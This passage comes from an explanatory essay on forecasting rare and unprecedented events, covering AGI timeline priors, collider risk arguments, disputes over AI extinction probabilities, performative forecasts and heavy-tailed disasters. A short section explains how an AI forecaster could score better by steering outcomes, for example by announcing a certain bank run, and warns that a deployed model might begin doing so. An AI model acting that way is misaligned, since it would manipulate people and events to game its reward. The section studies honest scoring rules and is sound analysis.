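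Davidson drew on several reference classes to choose N. Technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build suggested a first-year chance between 1/300 and 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transformed work and society suggested less than 1/130. Mathematicians resolve well-known conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, and this class had the best data but resembled AGI the least. Davidson considered these arguments fairly weak and chose a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value. After 64 failures, 1/300 becomes 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%.

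The next table shows how that chance changes with the year in which the count starts and with the first-year chance.

| Count starts in | 1/50 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable | 19% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956, when the field began | 12% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945, the first digital computer | 11% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650, early attempts to express reasoning in symbols | 3.7% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
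| 5000 BC, on the view that people have always tried to automate work | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

The start date matters most to someone who began as an optimist, because each failure surprises them more. The last row exaggerates this effect because it counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year in the 20th century. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress or economic growth, the figure for a 5000 BC start and a first-year chance of 1/300 rose from 0.22% to about 3%.

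What counts as a trial also matters. Davidson tried counting as a trial each 1% increase in the total years of researchers' work, and each 1% increase in the computing power used to build the largest AI system.

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

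The estimates rise down the table mainly because research effort and computing power were growing quickly, which meant many more trials would take place between 2020 and 2036. Davidson's weighted average of all the versions was 8%, and other plausible choices gave 1% to 18%.

The 64 years without AGI explain little of these differences. According to Davidson, a forecast below about 5% has to come mainly from a belief, held before the research started, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. The method also leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for adding such evidence, and by 2026 there was far more of it than in 2020.

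### The chance that a calculation is wrong

Forecasters can use theory instead of past cases to estimate the chance of some events that have never happened. Physicists, for example, have calculated that a particle collider has a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40.

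Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a forecaster should not simply adopt such a number. A calculation gives the chance of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The total chance is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose a model puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The possibility that the model is wrong contributes a risk of 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The total risk is therefore about 10,000 times the model's figure, and a better calculation that lowered that figure to one in a trillion would leave the total almost unchanged. Ord and colleagues use a more cautious example, with a 1 in 1,000 risk if the model is wrong, and still get a total of about one in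 a million.

They give several reasons to think that a 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not excessive. One study estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and many flawed papers never reach the point of retraction. An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations:

- In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth from its heat at 20 to 40 million years. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat, so the theory was inadequate.
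- In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.
- In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, shows how such risks add up. One analysis put the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year, but needed about 30 steps to get there. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety case had relied on the fact that the Earth and other bodies had survived natural bombardment by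 cosmic rays, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year, but experts had missed a flaw in an argument with very high stakes.

A mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than the calculated one, but a risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, while it can rise by much more. Another objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since no argument for the safety of even dropping a pencil is certain. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They add that separate arguments reduce the risk of error. The first argument in the safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, the newer machine near Geneva, was that any black holes would evaporate.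 The second was that black holes that did not evaporate could not lose their electric charge, which a dangerous one would have to do. The third was that stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

The least certain number in the formula is the risk if the argument fails. If that risk is 1%, the total in the example is one in 100,000, but if it is one in a million, the total is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that people have very little idea what value to use. The forecaster must again choose a prior without a record, so the formula is more useful as a reason to distrust a tiny estimate than as a way to replace it. Adding one in 100,000 to a 10% estimate barely changes it, so the formula matters little to people who already see a substantial risk from AI.

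### Whether these probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have no sound basis. They object that governments might restrict people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify, though they do not oppose assigning probabilities to one-off events in principle.

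They say a forecaster can justify a probability by induction from similar cases, by deduction from a theory, or by personal judgment backed by a good record. They accept that even unusual political events have reference classes, or sets of similar cases. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. But they think the classes proposed for AI, such as the extinction of animal species or the industrial revolution, give a forecaster no information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that there is no reliable theory to deduce this from.

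Forecasters are left with judgment, and their judgments differ widely. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot show who is right. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that if the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion questions to tell the two apart by their Brier scores.

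That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels, and about 80,000 questions are enough. If all the questions are about events with a true chance below 1%, about 800 are enough. Resolved questions can therefore show that someone exaggerates small chances. But the reference class problem remains, because a person's record on 800 such questions about elections and wars may be a poor guide to how well they judge the chance of extinction.

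Scott Alexander defends assigning probabilities to events that have never happened in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that a number expresses a judgment more clearly than "unlikely" or "very unlikely", which people interpret differently. A probability does not show how much the forecaster knows, and it does not have to. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone who cares about the difference can ask. He also points out that good forecasters' numbers are calibrated, so an oil trader who relied on them would do better than one who ignored them.

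This is a strong argument for using numbers, but the calibration was measured on questions that resolved. Alexander's argument about AI is weaker. He says that someone with no knowledge should give a 50% chance that AI will destroy the world, so anyone who objects must know something that justifies a different figure. But a person who lists three outcomes, such as destruction, prosperity and little change, could as easily start from one-third. The starting number depends on how someone divides the possibilities, which is the reference class problem again.

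Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting more than one number for a risk. Suppose a die has one face with a star, two blank faces and three that nobody has seen. One face in six is known to have a star, and Lohn calls this share Belief. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. A probability estimate based only on the visible faces is one in three. For AI, a 25% estimate of extinction could come from someone who thinks the evidence is nearly complete and mostly reassuring, or from someone who thinks there is almost no evidence either way. Lohn suggests that some of the disagreement between experts comes from treating these positions as the same.

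Policymakers could ask for this extra information without adopting the mathematics, by asking how much the forecast would change if particular evidence appeared. For example, a 50% forecast of heads will not change after a hundred flips if the coin is known to be fair, but it probably will if the coin's bias is unknown.

People who reject numerical forecasts still make judgments about risk. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and asks by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others, but that is a principle about policy, not forecasting. It may justify ignoring a shaky 10% estimate when deciding on a ban, but it does not show that the true chance is small.

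### Events nobody asked about

A forecaster can also fail by never considering the event. Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 year-ahead outlooks from 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs and the International Monetary Fund, and a second researcher scored each one independently. Only 16% named the event that later moved markets, and only three forecasts explained how it would affect an investor's portfolio. A Brier score cannot measure this failure, because there is no forecast of the missing event to score.

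The 16% figure is rough. The outlooks cover only about a decade of market-moving events, and several banks that miss the same event provide little more evidence than one. The decisive event is also easier to identify afterward, and there is no obvious standard for how many such events a good forecaster would have named. Even so, the failure seems common enough for forecasters to plan for it.

More research on the listed risks does not help forecast the ones that nobody thought to list. The forecaster can instead estimate the chance of a surprise. Each surprise may be new, but a firm that keeps its old outlooks can count how often they missed the year's main event. If they missed it in eight of the past ten years, the rule of succession gives a 9/12 chance, or 75%, that next year's outlook will miss it too. The firm can then prepare for consequences that many different causes could produce,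 such as a sudden loss of credit or a closed shipping route.

Mouynes points out that a vague warning such as "AI is a risk" is a theme and not a forecast, since it has no probability or deadline. She advises stating which event to watch for, what effect it would have and by what date.

### Information that does help

The most useful evidence about an event without precedent often concerns how it would come about. For example, nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests indicate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether any theory of a rare disaster also predicts smaller, more common accidents, because forecasters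 can compare those predictions with the record.

Precursors, the events that would come before a disaster, can help too, although counting them may add very little. Suppose that 16 of the 81 years since 1945 included a nuclear close call and that none of these led to an attack. Laplace's rule gives a 17/83 chance of a close call next year and a 1/18 chance that it leads to an attack. Their product is 1.1%, almost the same as the 1.2% from the quiet years alone, because both estimates use nearly the same information. The details of each close call could change the estimate more than the count does. For example, 1/18 is probably too high if a second, independent warning system caught most of the false alarms, but it may be too low if one officer's decision to disobey procedure prevented an attack.

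Forecasters can also score their predictions about intermediate events. Hickman imagines a skeptic who gives AI a one in a million chance of causing an existential catastrophe and a worried person who says 10%. The skeptic gives a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the worried person gives 80%. If it happens, the evidence favors the worried person's view of such attacks by 80 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favors the skeptic's by about 5 to 1. Either result would be evidence about whose view of AI is more accurate up to that point, but neither would test the step from a blackout to an existential catastrophe.

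Writing the numbers down also exposes contradictions that someone who only called the risk "negligible" might never notice. In Hickman's example, the skeptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand after the attack. But a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by one in a thousand is one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's total of one in a million. The skeptic must either raise the current estimate or react less to the attack.

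*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability of extinction from AI into four components and reports that, as far as its authors know, nobody has asked experts to estimate them. Without those estimates, researchers can still ask which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the assessment and which precautions would work under a wide range of conditions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out.

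Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasting AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a record on them, but they warn that the wording of a question can make the answer almost irrelevant. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The question defined this as performance on graduate-level exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy, since exam results do not even show whether AI will replace workers. A better question would be one on which people who disagree about the risk make different predictions, such as whether companies will let AI systems run a power grid without human approval.

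## Forecasts that change the outcome they predict

When people act on a forecast, it can go wrong even if the event has a long record, because the record only shows what happened before anyone published the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. A video site that expects a visitor to like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a clear road sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

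### Whether a public forecast can be correct

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because an authoritative forecast would change the activity it described. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) recounts his example, in which Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty will be waiting at Dover, Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can work that out too, and so on without end.

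The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect in 1948. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was an imaginary bank run, in which a sound bank fails because its depositors believe it will.

In 1954, two papers showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* studied prices, and a paper by Herbert Simon studied elections in which voters shift toward the leader or the underdog. Both results require only that people's response be continuous, so that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

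Let R(f) be the chance of the event when the published forecast is f. A forecast is correct if R(f) = f, which makes f a fixed point of R. Because R(f) is a probability, R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1. If R has no jumps, R(f) must therefore equal f for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

Suppose an outbreak has an 80% chance if nobody issues a warning, and people take more precautions the higher the published forecast is, so that

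R(f) = 0.8 − 0.6f.

Suppose that when an agency publishes an outbreak probability of f, the actual probability becomes 0.8 − 0.6f. If it publishes 80%, outbreaks will occur only 32% of the time. Setting f = 0.8 − 0.6f gives f = 0.5, so 50% is the only forecast that stays correct after publication.

Now suppose the public ignores any forecast below 50% but takes full precautions at 50% or above, which cuts the chance from 80% to 20%. No published forecast can then be correct, because any forecast below 50% leaves the chance at 80%, and any forecast of 50% or more lowers it to 20%.

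*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics, among them Richard Henshel, who think that real social responses are seldom continuous and that the 1954 result therefore rarely applies. Whether a response is continuous depends largely on who responds. A million households with different levels of caution produce a nearly smooth overall response even if each one acts all at once, while a single ministry that closes schools when the forecast reaches 50% produces a jump.

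Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can get around the jump by randomizing. In the example with the 50% threshold, the agency would publish 49% half the time and 50% the other half. Outbreaks would follow 80% of the 49% forecasts and 20% of the 50% forecasts, which is half of all forecasts. The agency would therefore appear well calibrated on any check that treats 49% and 50% as nearly the same forecast. The forecaster doesn't need to know the response in advance, because it can be learned from published forecasts and their outcomes. But these forecasts score 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%, and Perdomo shows that such forecasts can be fully calibrated while explaining none of the variation in outcomes.

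### Stable forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Forecasters rarely know R, so they publish a forecast, see what happens and update. If the public responds gradually, an agency that starts at 80% will observe 32%, publish that, observe 61%, and continue through 44% and 54% toward 50%. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the last. With the 50% threshold, the forecast alternates between 80% and 20% forever and is off by 60 points every time, however many outbreaks the agency records between updates.

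Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, built a general theory of this process for machine-learning models, which companies often retrain on new data. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the model's loss curves upward around its best setting, and β is how strongly a shift in the data changes the slope of that loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so people's response has to be weak enough to keep this ratio below 1. If the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that most later work still required small changes in predictions to cause only small changes in the data. Perdomo's randomized forecasts do not need this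 requirement.

A stable forecast is the best forecast for the conditions it creates, so data collected after publication give no reason to change it. But a different forecast can score better. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, an event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 50%, and each extra point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to the chance. The stable forecast is 75%, which is correct and has an expected Brier score of 0.188. A forecast of 83% raises the chance to 77% and improves the expected score to 0.183. The exaggerated forecast no longer matches the event's actual chance, but it makes the event easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning.

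The size of the exaggeration follows from minimizing the expected Brier score. Unless the best-scoring forecast is 0 or 1, it satisfies

f − R(f) = R′(f) × (f − 0.5),

where R′(f) is how much the chance moves for each unit of change in the forecast. The misstatement equals the strength of the influence multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50%. If forecasts are self-fulfilling, the Brier score rewards exaggeration, and if they are self-defeating, it rewards shading toward 50%.

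There can also be several correct forecasts. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI publishes the chance of a bank run, which readers use to decide whether to withdraw their money. Given how readers respond in the paper's example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be correct if published. An AI that starts at 55% and keeps updating drifts down to 10%, while one that starts at 65% climbs to 90%. Both end up with forecasts that match the outcomes, but the bank will probably survive in the first case and probably fail in the second.

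In this example, the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each score 0.09. An AI gets the best score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run about 95% likely.

### Rewarding honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when a forecast can change the outcome, every strictly proper scoring rule has cases in which exactly one forecast is correct but a different one scores better. In their simulations with a rule equivalent to the Brier score, the best-scoring forecasts were often wrong by more than five to ten percentage points.

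For yes-or-no questions, a partial remedy exists if the forecaster's influence is limited. The best-scoring forecast misstates the probability by at most the strength of that influence, times how much the forecaster's score gains from a shift in the outcome, divided by how sharply the rule penalizes misreporting. The rule's designer can make that penalty large enough, relative to the gain, to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they want. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, such as which of five parties will win.

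Changing how forecasts are produced works more generally. Prediction markets and repeated retraining have both been shown to lead to correct or nearly correct forecasts. In retraining, each update treats the latest outcomes as given, so the forecaster gets no credit for influencing them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring forecasters against each other in a zero-sum contest. A forecast that makes the world easier to predict then helps the rival as much as its author, so forecasters gain nothing by steering outcomes.

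The same problem could arise with AI systems that people use only for predictions. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a model whose prediction of a fall in share prices causes a sell-off, and so the fall. A model that selects among self-fulfilling forecasts may favor stable, easily predicted futures, which are not necessarily good. Training on questions that have already resolved does not reward steering outcomes, because nobody can influence the past. However, *Joint Scoring Rules* warns that a capable model might still start steering outcomes once it is in use and its forecasts can affect them.

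### Measured effects of published forecasts

The best evidence that published forecasts change behavior comes from elections. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an imaginary Senate race. Some saw a candidate's projected vote share, 55%, and others saw the equivalent chance of winning, 87%. Those who saw the vote share expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote, while those who saw the chance of winning expected 64.6%.

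They then tested whether this confidence keeps people from voting. In an online game, 1,171 people joined one of two teams in each of five rounds. Voting for the team cost $1, and each player won $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. The researchers assigned the forecasts at random. Voting fell by 3.4% when the forecast put a team's chance of winning 20 points above or below 50%, and by 6.9% when it was 40 points above or below. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect.

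Lower turnout changes the winner only if it affects one side more, and Westwood and colleagues found no difference between leading and trailing teams in their game. They still suspect that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016, because forecasting sites had left-leaning audiences and she lost Michigan by 0.2 points. The game cannot establish this, since paying a $1 fee is a poor stand-in for going to the polls. But the researchers also cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower in places that voted after exit polls were released.

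On the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Their odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Little else was happening at the time, so the faulty forecast probably caused both increases.

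Researchers disagree about whether forecasts move voters toward the leading candidate or the trailing one. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect toward leading parties, an underdog effect toward trailing ones, and conflicting accounts of how strong each is. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a case in which a confident forecast leads the favorite's supporters to stay home, pulling the race back toward 50%. In this model, a candidate who would have a 90% chance without any forecast has a 64% chance once a 90% forecast is published. The forecast that remains accurate after publication is about 78%.

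### Why data on the response helps

More data on the target would not have helped the outbreak agency. If it knows the unwarned risk perfectly but ignores how people respond to the forecast, it will publish 80%, which is wrong by 48 points if people respond gradually. If it instead has a rough estimate of the response, and thinks each point in the forecast lowers the risk by 0.5 points rather than the true 0.6, it will publish 53% and see outbreaks 48% of the time, an error of about five points.

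In one theoretical setting, using more data can rule out a correct forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

Data on how people respond to a forecast are harder to collect than data on the target. Agencies publish high forecasts when the danger is high, so a simple comparison of forecasts with outcomes mixes the effect of the forecast with the effect of the danger and can make warnings look useless or harmful. The forecaster needs cases in which the forecast changed but the danger didn't. The FiveThirtyEight error was one such case, and an agency could create others by randomly varying the timing or wording of its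 warnings between similar towns.

AI may provide a cheaper first estimate of how people will react to a published forecast. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) reports that AI predictions of how economic interventions would affect people were much better than assuming no effect or using the average effect found in other papers. The models' ranges of likely effects were also about the right width. Reactions to a forecast are a special kind of effect, so a forecaster would still have to check the estimate against real responses.

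### Opponents who adapt

An opponent may try to prove a forecast wrong, unlike people who respond to an outbreak warning. If a general forecasts where the enemy will attack and sends reinforcements there, and the enemy can see them, the enemy will attack somewhere else. Records of past attacks are little help in predicting where. Knowing what the enemy stands to gain is more useful.

Suppose reaching Dover is worth 1 to Holmes, escaping at the earlier station is worth 0.5, and being caught is worth 0. If Moriarty knew which station Holmes would choose, he would wait there. Holmes's best plan is to go to Dover one time in three, because Moriarty then does equally well at either station. Moriarty should wait at Dover two times in three. A forecaster who knew only that Holmes preferred Dover would overestimate the chance of his going there. A forecaster who worked out the game would put it at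 one-third and could do no better, because Holmes has to remain unpredictable to survive.

*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes two ways to represent people who adapt to a predictive model. One calculates their best response from what they want. The other, performative prediction, assumes only that their behavior changes smoothly as that model changes. The first approach makes sense for opponents, who may switch abruptly as soon as a better option appears.

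In markets, competitors remove whatever made a forecast profitable. Astral Codex Ten describes the founder of an AI forecasting company who turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. He did not expect to repeat it, because his AI had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems were after the rest. His forecasts could stay just as accurate and earn him much less.

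Some opponents tamper with the evidence instead. Techdirt's *Prediction Markets Promised Better Information* (2026) applies Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target, to prediction markets. Bettors with a lot of money at stake have a reason to corrupt the information that settles the bet, and Astral Codex Ten mentions people threatening journalists to suppress reporting that would cost them money. Reading more cannot fix this if the people who profit from a wrong forecast have influenced the sources.

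### When many people consult the same AI forecasters

A forecast that few people read has little influence, however strongly each reader reacts. Suppose the outbreak forecast lowers the risk by 0.6 points for each point it predicts when everyone sees it. If only a tenth of the public saw it, the effect would be about 0.06 points, and an agency that published 80% without accounting for this effect would be off by only about five points. If everyone saw it, the same forecast would be off by 48 points, with no change in the forecaster's skill. An AI forecaster's record from when it had few users may therefore overstate how accurate it will be once millions consult it.

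The audience is likely to grow because AI forecasts are cheap. Astral Codex Ten got one on the common cold in five minutes for $8, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes several companies selling forecasts on subjects from the stock market to the Strait of Hormuz. Different systems may also give similar answers. For example, two rival AI forecasters gave probabilities of 7% and 8.8% that the rate of colds would halve by 2040.

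When people rely on many independent forecasters, some prepare too much and others too little, so their mistakes partly cancel, but people who all use the same system make the same mistake at once. Companies may also program their software to act when the forecast passes a round number, which would turn a smooth response into a jump like the one that left no correct forecast for the outbreak. And if news reports and market prices already reflect one AI's forecast, another AI that reads them may mistake them for independent evidence.

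A shared forecast can also help people coordinate. Kakade and Foster, in *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, prove that if all players in a repeated game act on one calibrated public forecast, their play approaches a mix of Nash equilibria, which are situations where nobody gains by changing only their own action. An equilibrium isn't necessarily a good outcome. For example, a bank run is an equilibrium because nobody gains by being the only depositor who leaves money in a failing bank.

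AI forecasts could also discourage people from attempting something difficult. Astral Codex Ten asked the same two systems about a US-China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers. One gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. Scott Alexander, whose movement is putting money and effort into such a treaty, decided the question was outside the systems' expertise. If the treaty's supporters had believed the forecasts and given up, it would have become less likely, and its failure would have counted as evidence that the forecasts were right.

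*From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) warns that AI forecasts could become self-fulfilling by influencing officials, markets and public opinion. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a paper on training AI forecasters, calls for research on the problem. The concern is reasonable, but the effects measured so far come from election forecasts that people built with statistical models, so AI forecasts could have more or less influence.

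Concentration also lets the companies behind these systems influence events. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews work on performative power, which measures how much a firm's predictions can change people's behavior. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, is uneasy about forecasts from systems controlled by the world's most powerful companies, since predictions are often attempts to shape the future. If an event has several correct forecasts, as the bank run did, a company could influence the outcome by publishing whichever one suited it and still have a perfect calibration record.

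### Publish, withhold or forecast conditionally

A forecaster has to decide whether accuracy is the goal. The table shows the options for the agency whose public responds gradually, assuming that people who hear nothing take no precautions.

| What the agency does | Chance of an outbreak | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its 80% forecast private | 80% | 0.16 |
| Publishes 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
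| Publishes 80% | 32% | 0.45 |
| Publishes 100% | 20% | 0.80 |

The forecasts that prevent the most outbreaks have the worst accuracy scores. An agency would best protect its record by issuing no forecast, but it would do the most to prevent this year's outbreak by announcing that the outbreak is certain. Announcing certainty would probably stop working before long, because people who see that only a fifth of the outbreaks announced as certain occur will stop taking precautions.

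Publishing the correct number, 50%, lets the agency be honest and still prevents some outbreaks. To find that number, the agency has to estimate how people will respond to the forecast, and their response can't jump sharply as the published number changes. How the agency presents the number also matters. Westwood and colleagues found that showing people a candidate's chance of winning discouraged them from voting, while showing a projected vote share did not.

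Withholding a forecast makes sense when an opponent would exploit it, or when publishing it could cause the harm it predicts, as a rumor that a bank will fail can. The decision maker can still use the forecast privately. But a secret warning protects only the people who receive it, and actions based on it may reveal it.

It is often best to give a separate forecast for each possible response. The agency would say that the chance of an outbreak is 80% if people do nothing and 20% if they take full precautions. Both numbers stay correct whatever people decide, as long as the forecast affects the outbreak only through those precautions. This is true even with the threshold that left no single number correct.

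Conditional forecasts can still mislead in two ways. *Joint Scoring Rules* points out that a forecaster may misreport one of them to influence which action people choose. An agency that announced a 99% risk of an outbreak without precautions might frighten everyone into taking them, which would leave the forecast untested. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a conditional forecast may also fail to answer the causal question. Towns that take precautions may be the ones where people are already falling ill, so outbreaks could be more common among them even if precautions work. The agency needs to estimate what would happen in the same town with and without precautions. AI forecasters are still weaker at conditional questions than at ordinary ones.

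Recht (2026), in *Beyond the Forecast*, would put less effort into the forecast number and more into working out what might happen and how to respond. This is especially useful when the response to a forecast decides the outcome. A health agency that has planned for its warning being either heeded or ignored can publish a forecast for each case and then watch which one occurs.

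## Estimating the chance of rare disasters from short records

People who forecast great wars, severe pandemics or dam failures may see one such event in a lifetime, or none. They have less chance to learn from their mistakes than an agency that issues outbreak warnings every year. With so few cases, it is hard to tell how likely the disaster is or whose forecasts are any good.

### What quiet years are worth

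Suppose two engineers disagree about a dam. One puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100 a year and the other at 1 in 1,000. A quiet year has a 99% chance on one view and a 99.9% chance on the other, so it favors the lower estimate by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009 to 1. After n quiet years the evidence amounts to (0.999/0.99)ⁿ to 1. It reaches 20 to 1, a common threshold for strong evidence, after

ln 20 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 331 years.

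The 81 years since anyone used a nuclear weapon in war favor an annual chance of 1 in 1,000 over 1 in 100 by about 2 to 1. A single use would favor the higher estimate by 10 to 1, which would cancel the evidence from 254 quiet years. Favoring 1 in 10,000 over 1 in 1,000 by 20 to 1 would take about 3,300 quiet years.

Scoring the engineers on many dams runs into the same problem. If the true chance is 1%, saying 0.1% raises the expected Brier score by only 0.009², or 0.000081, per question. But if a failure would kill 10,000 people, an engineer who says 0.1% expects 10 deaths a year from each dam when the right figure is 100. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) makes this criticism of probability scores in general. A probability cannot go above 1 but a loss can be enormous, so a small error in the probability can produce a large error in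 the expected loss.

Each dam that fails favors the 1% forecast by 10 to 1, and each dam that holds favors the 0.1% forecast by 1.009 to 1. If the 1% forecast is correct, the evidence for it, averaged on a logarithmic scale, reaches 20 to 1 after about 213 comparable, independent questions. Those questions would include only about two failures, so the result depends heavily on luck.

| Failures in 213 questions | Chance | Evidence favors | Better Brier score |
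|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0.1% forecast, by 7 to 1 | 0.1% forecast |
| 1 | 25% | 1% forecast, by 1.5 to 1 | 0.1% forecast |
| 2 | 27% | 1% forecast, by 15 to 1 | 1% forecast |
| 3 or more | 36% | 1% forecast, by about 150 to 1 or more | 1% forecast |

The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score 37% of the time. The better forecaster's expected advantage in Brier score would reach twice its standard error only after nearly 2,000 questions.

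### Why averages mislead

The size of a disaster can be even harder to forecast than its chance. Losses have a heavy tail when a few very large ones can make up most of the total. The usual model is a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to x^(−α). A smaller α means a heavier tail.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates a power law by supposing that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average of 1.7 meters. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. War deaths follow a similar pattern. Half of interstate wars since 1823 killed fewer than about 8,000 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Clauset's estimate for the larger wars corresponds to a tail exponent (α) of 0.53, which means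 that wars ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

When α is below 1, the average number of deaths is infinite. Events with ten times as many deaths are less than ten times as rare, so each tenfold increase in deaths adds more to the average than the one before.

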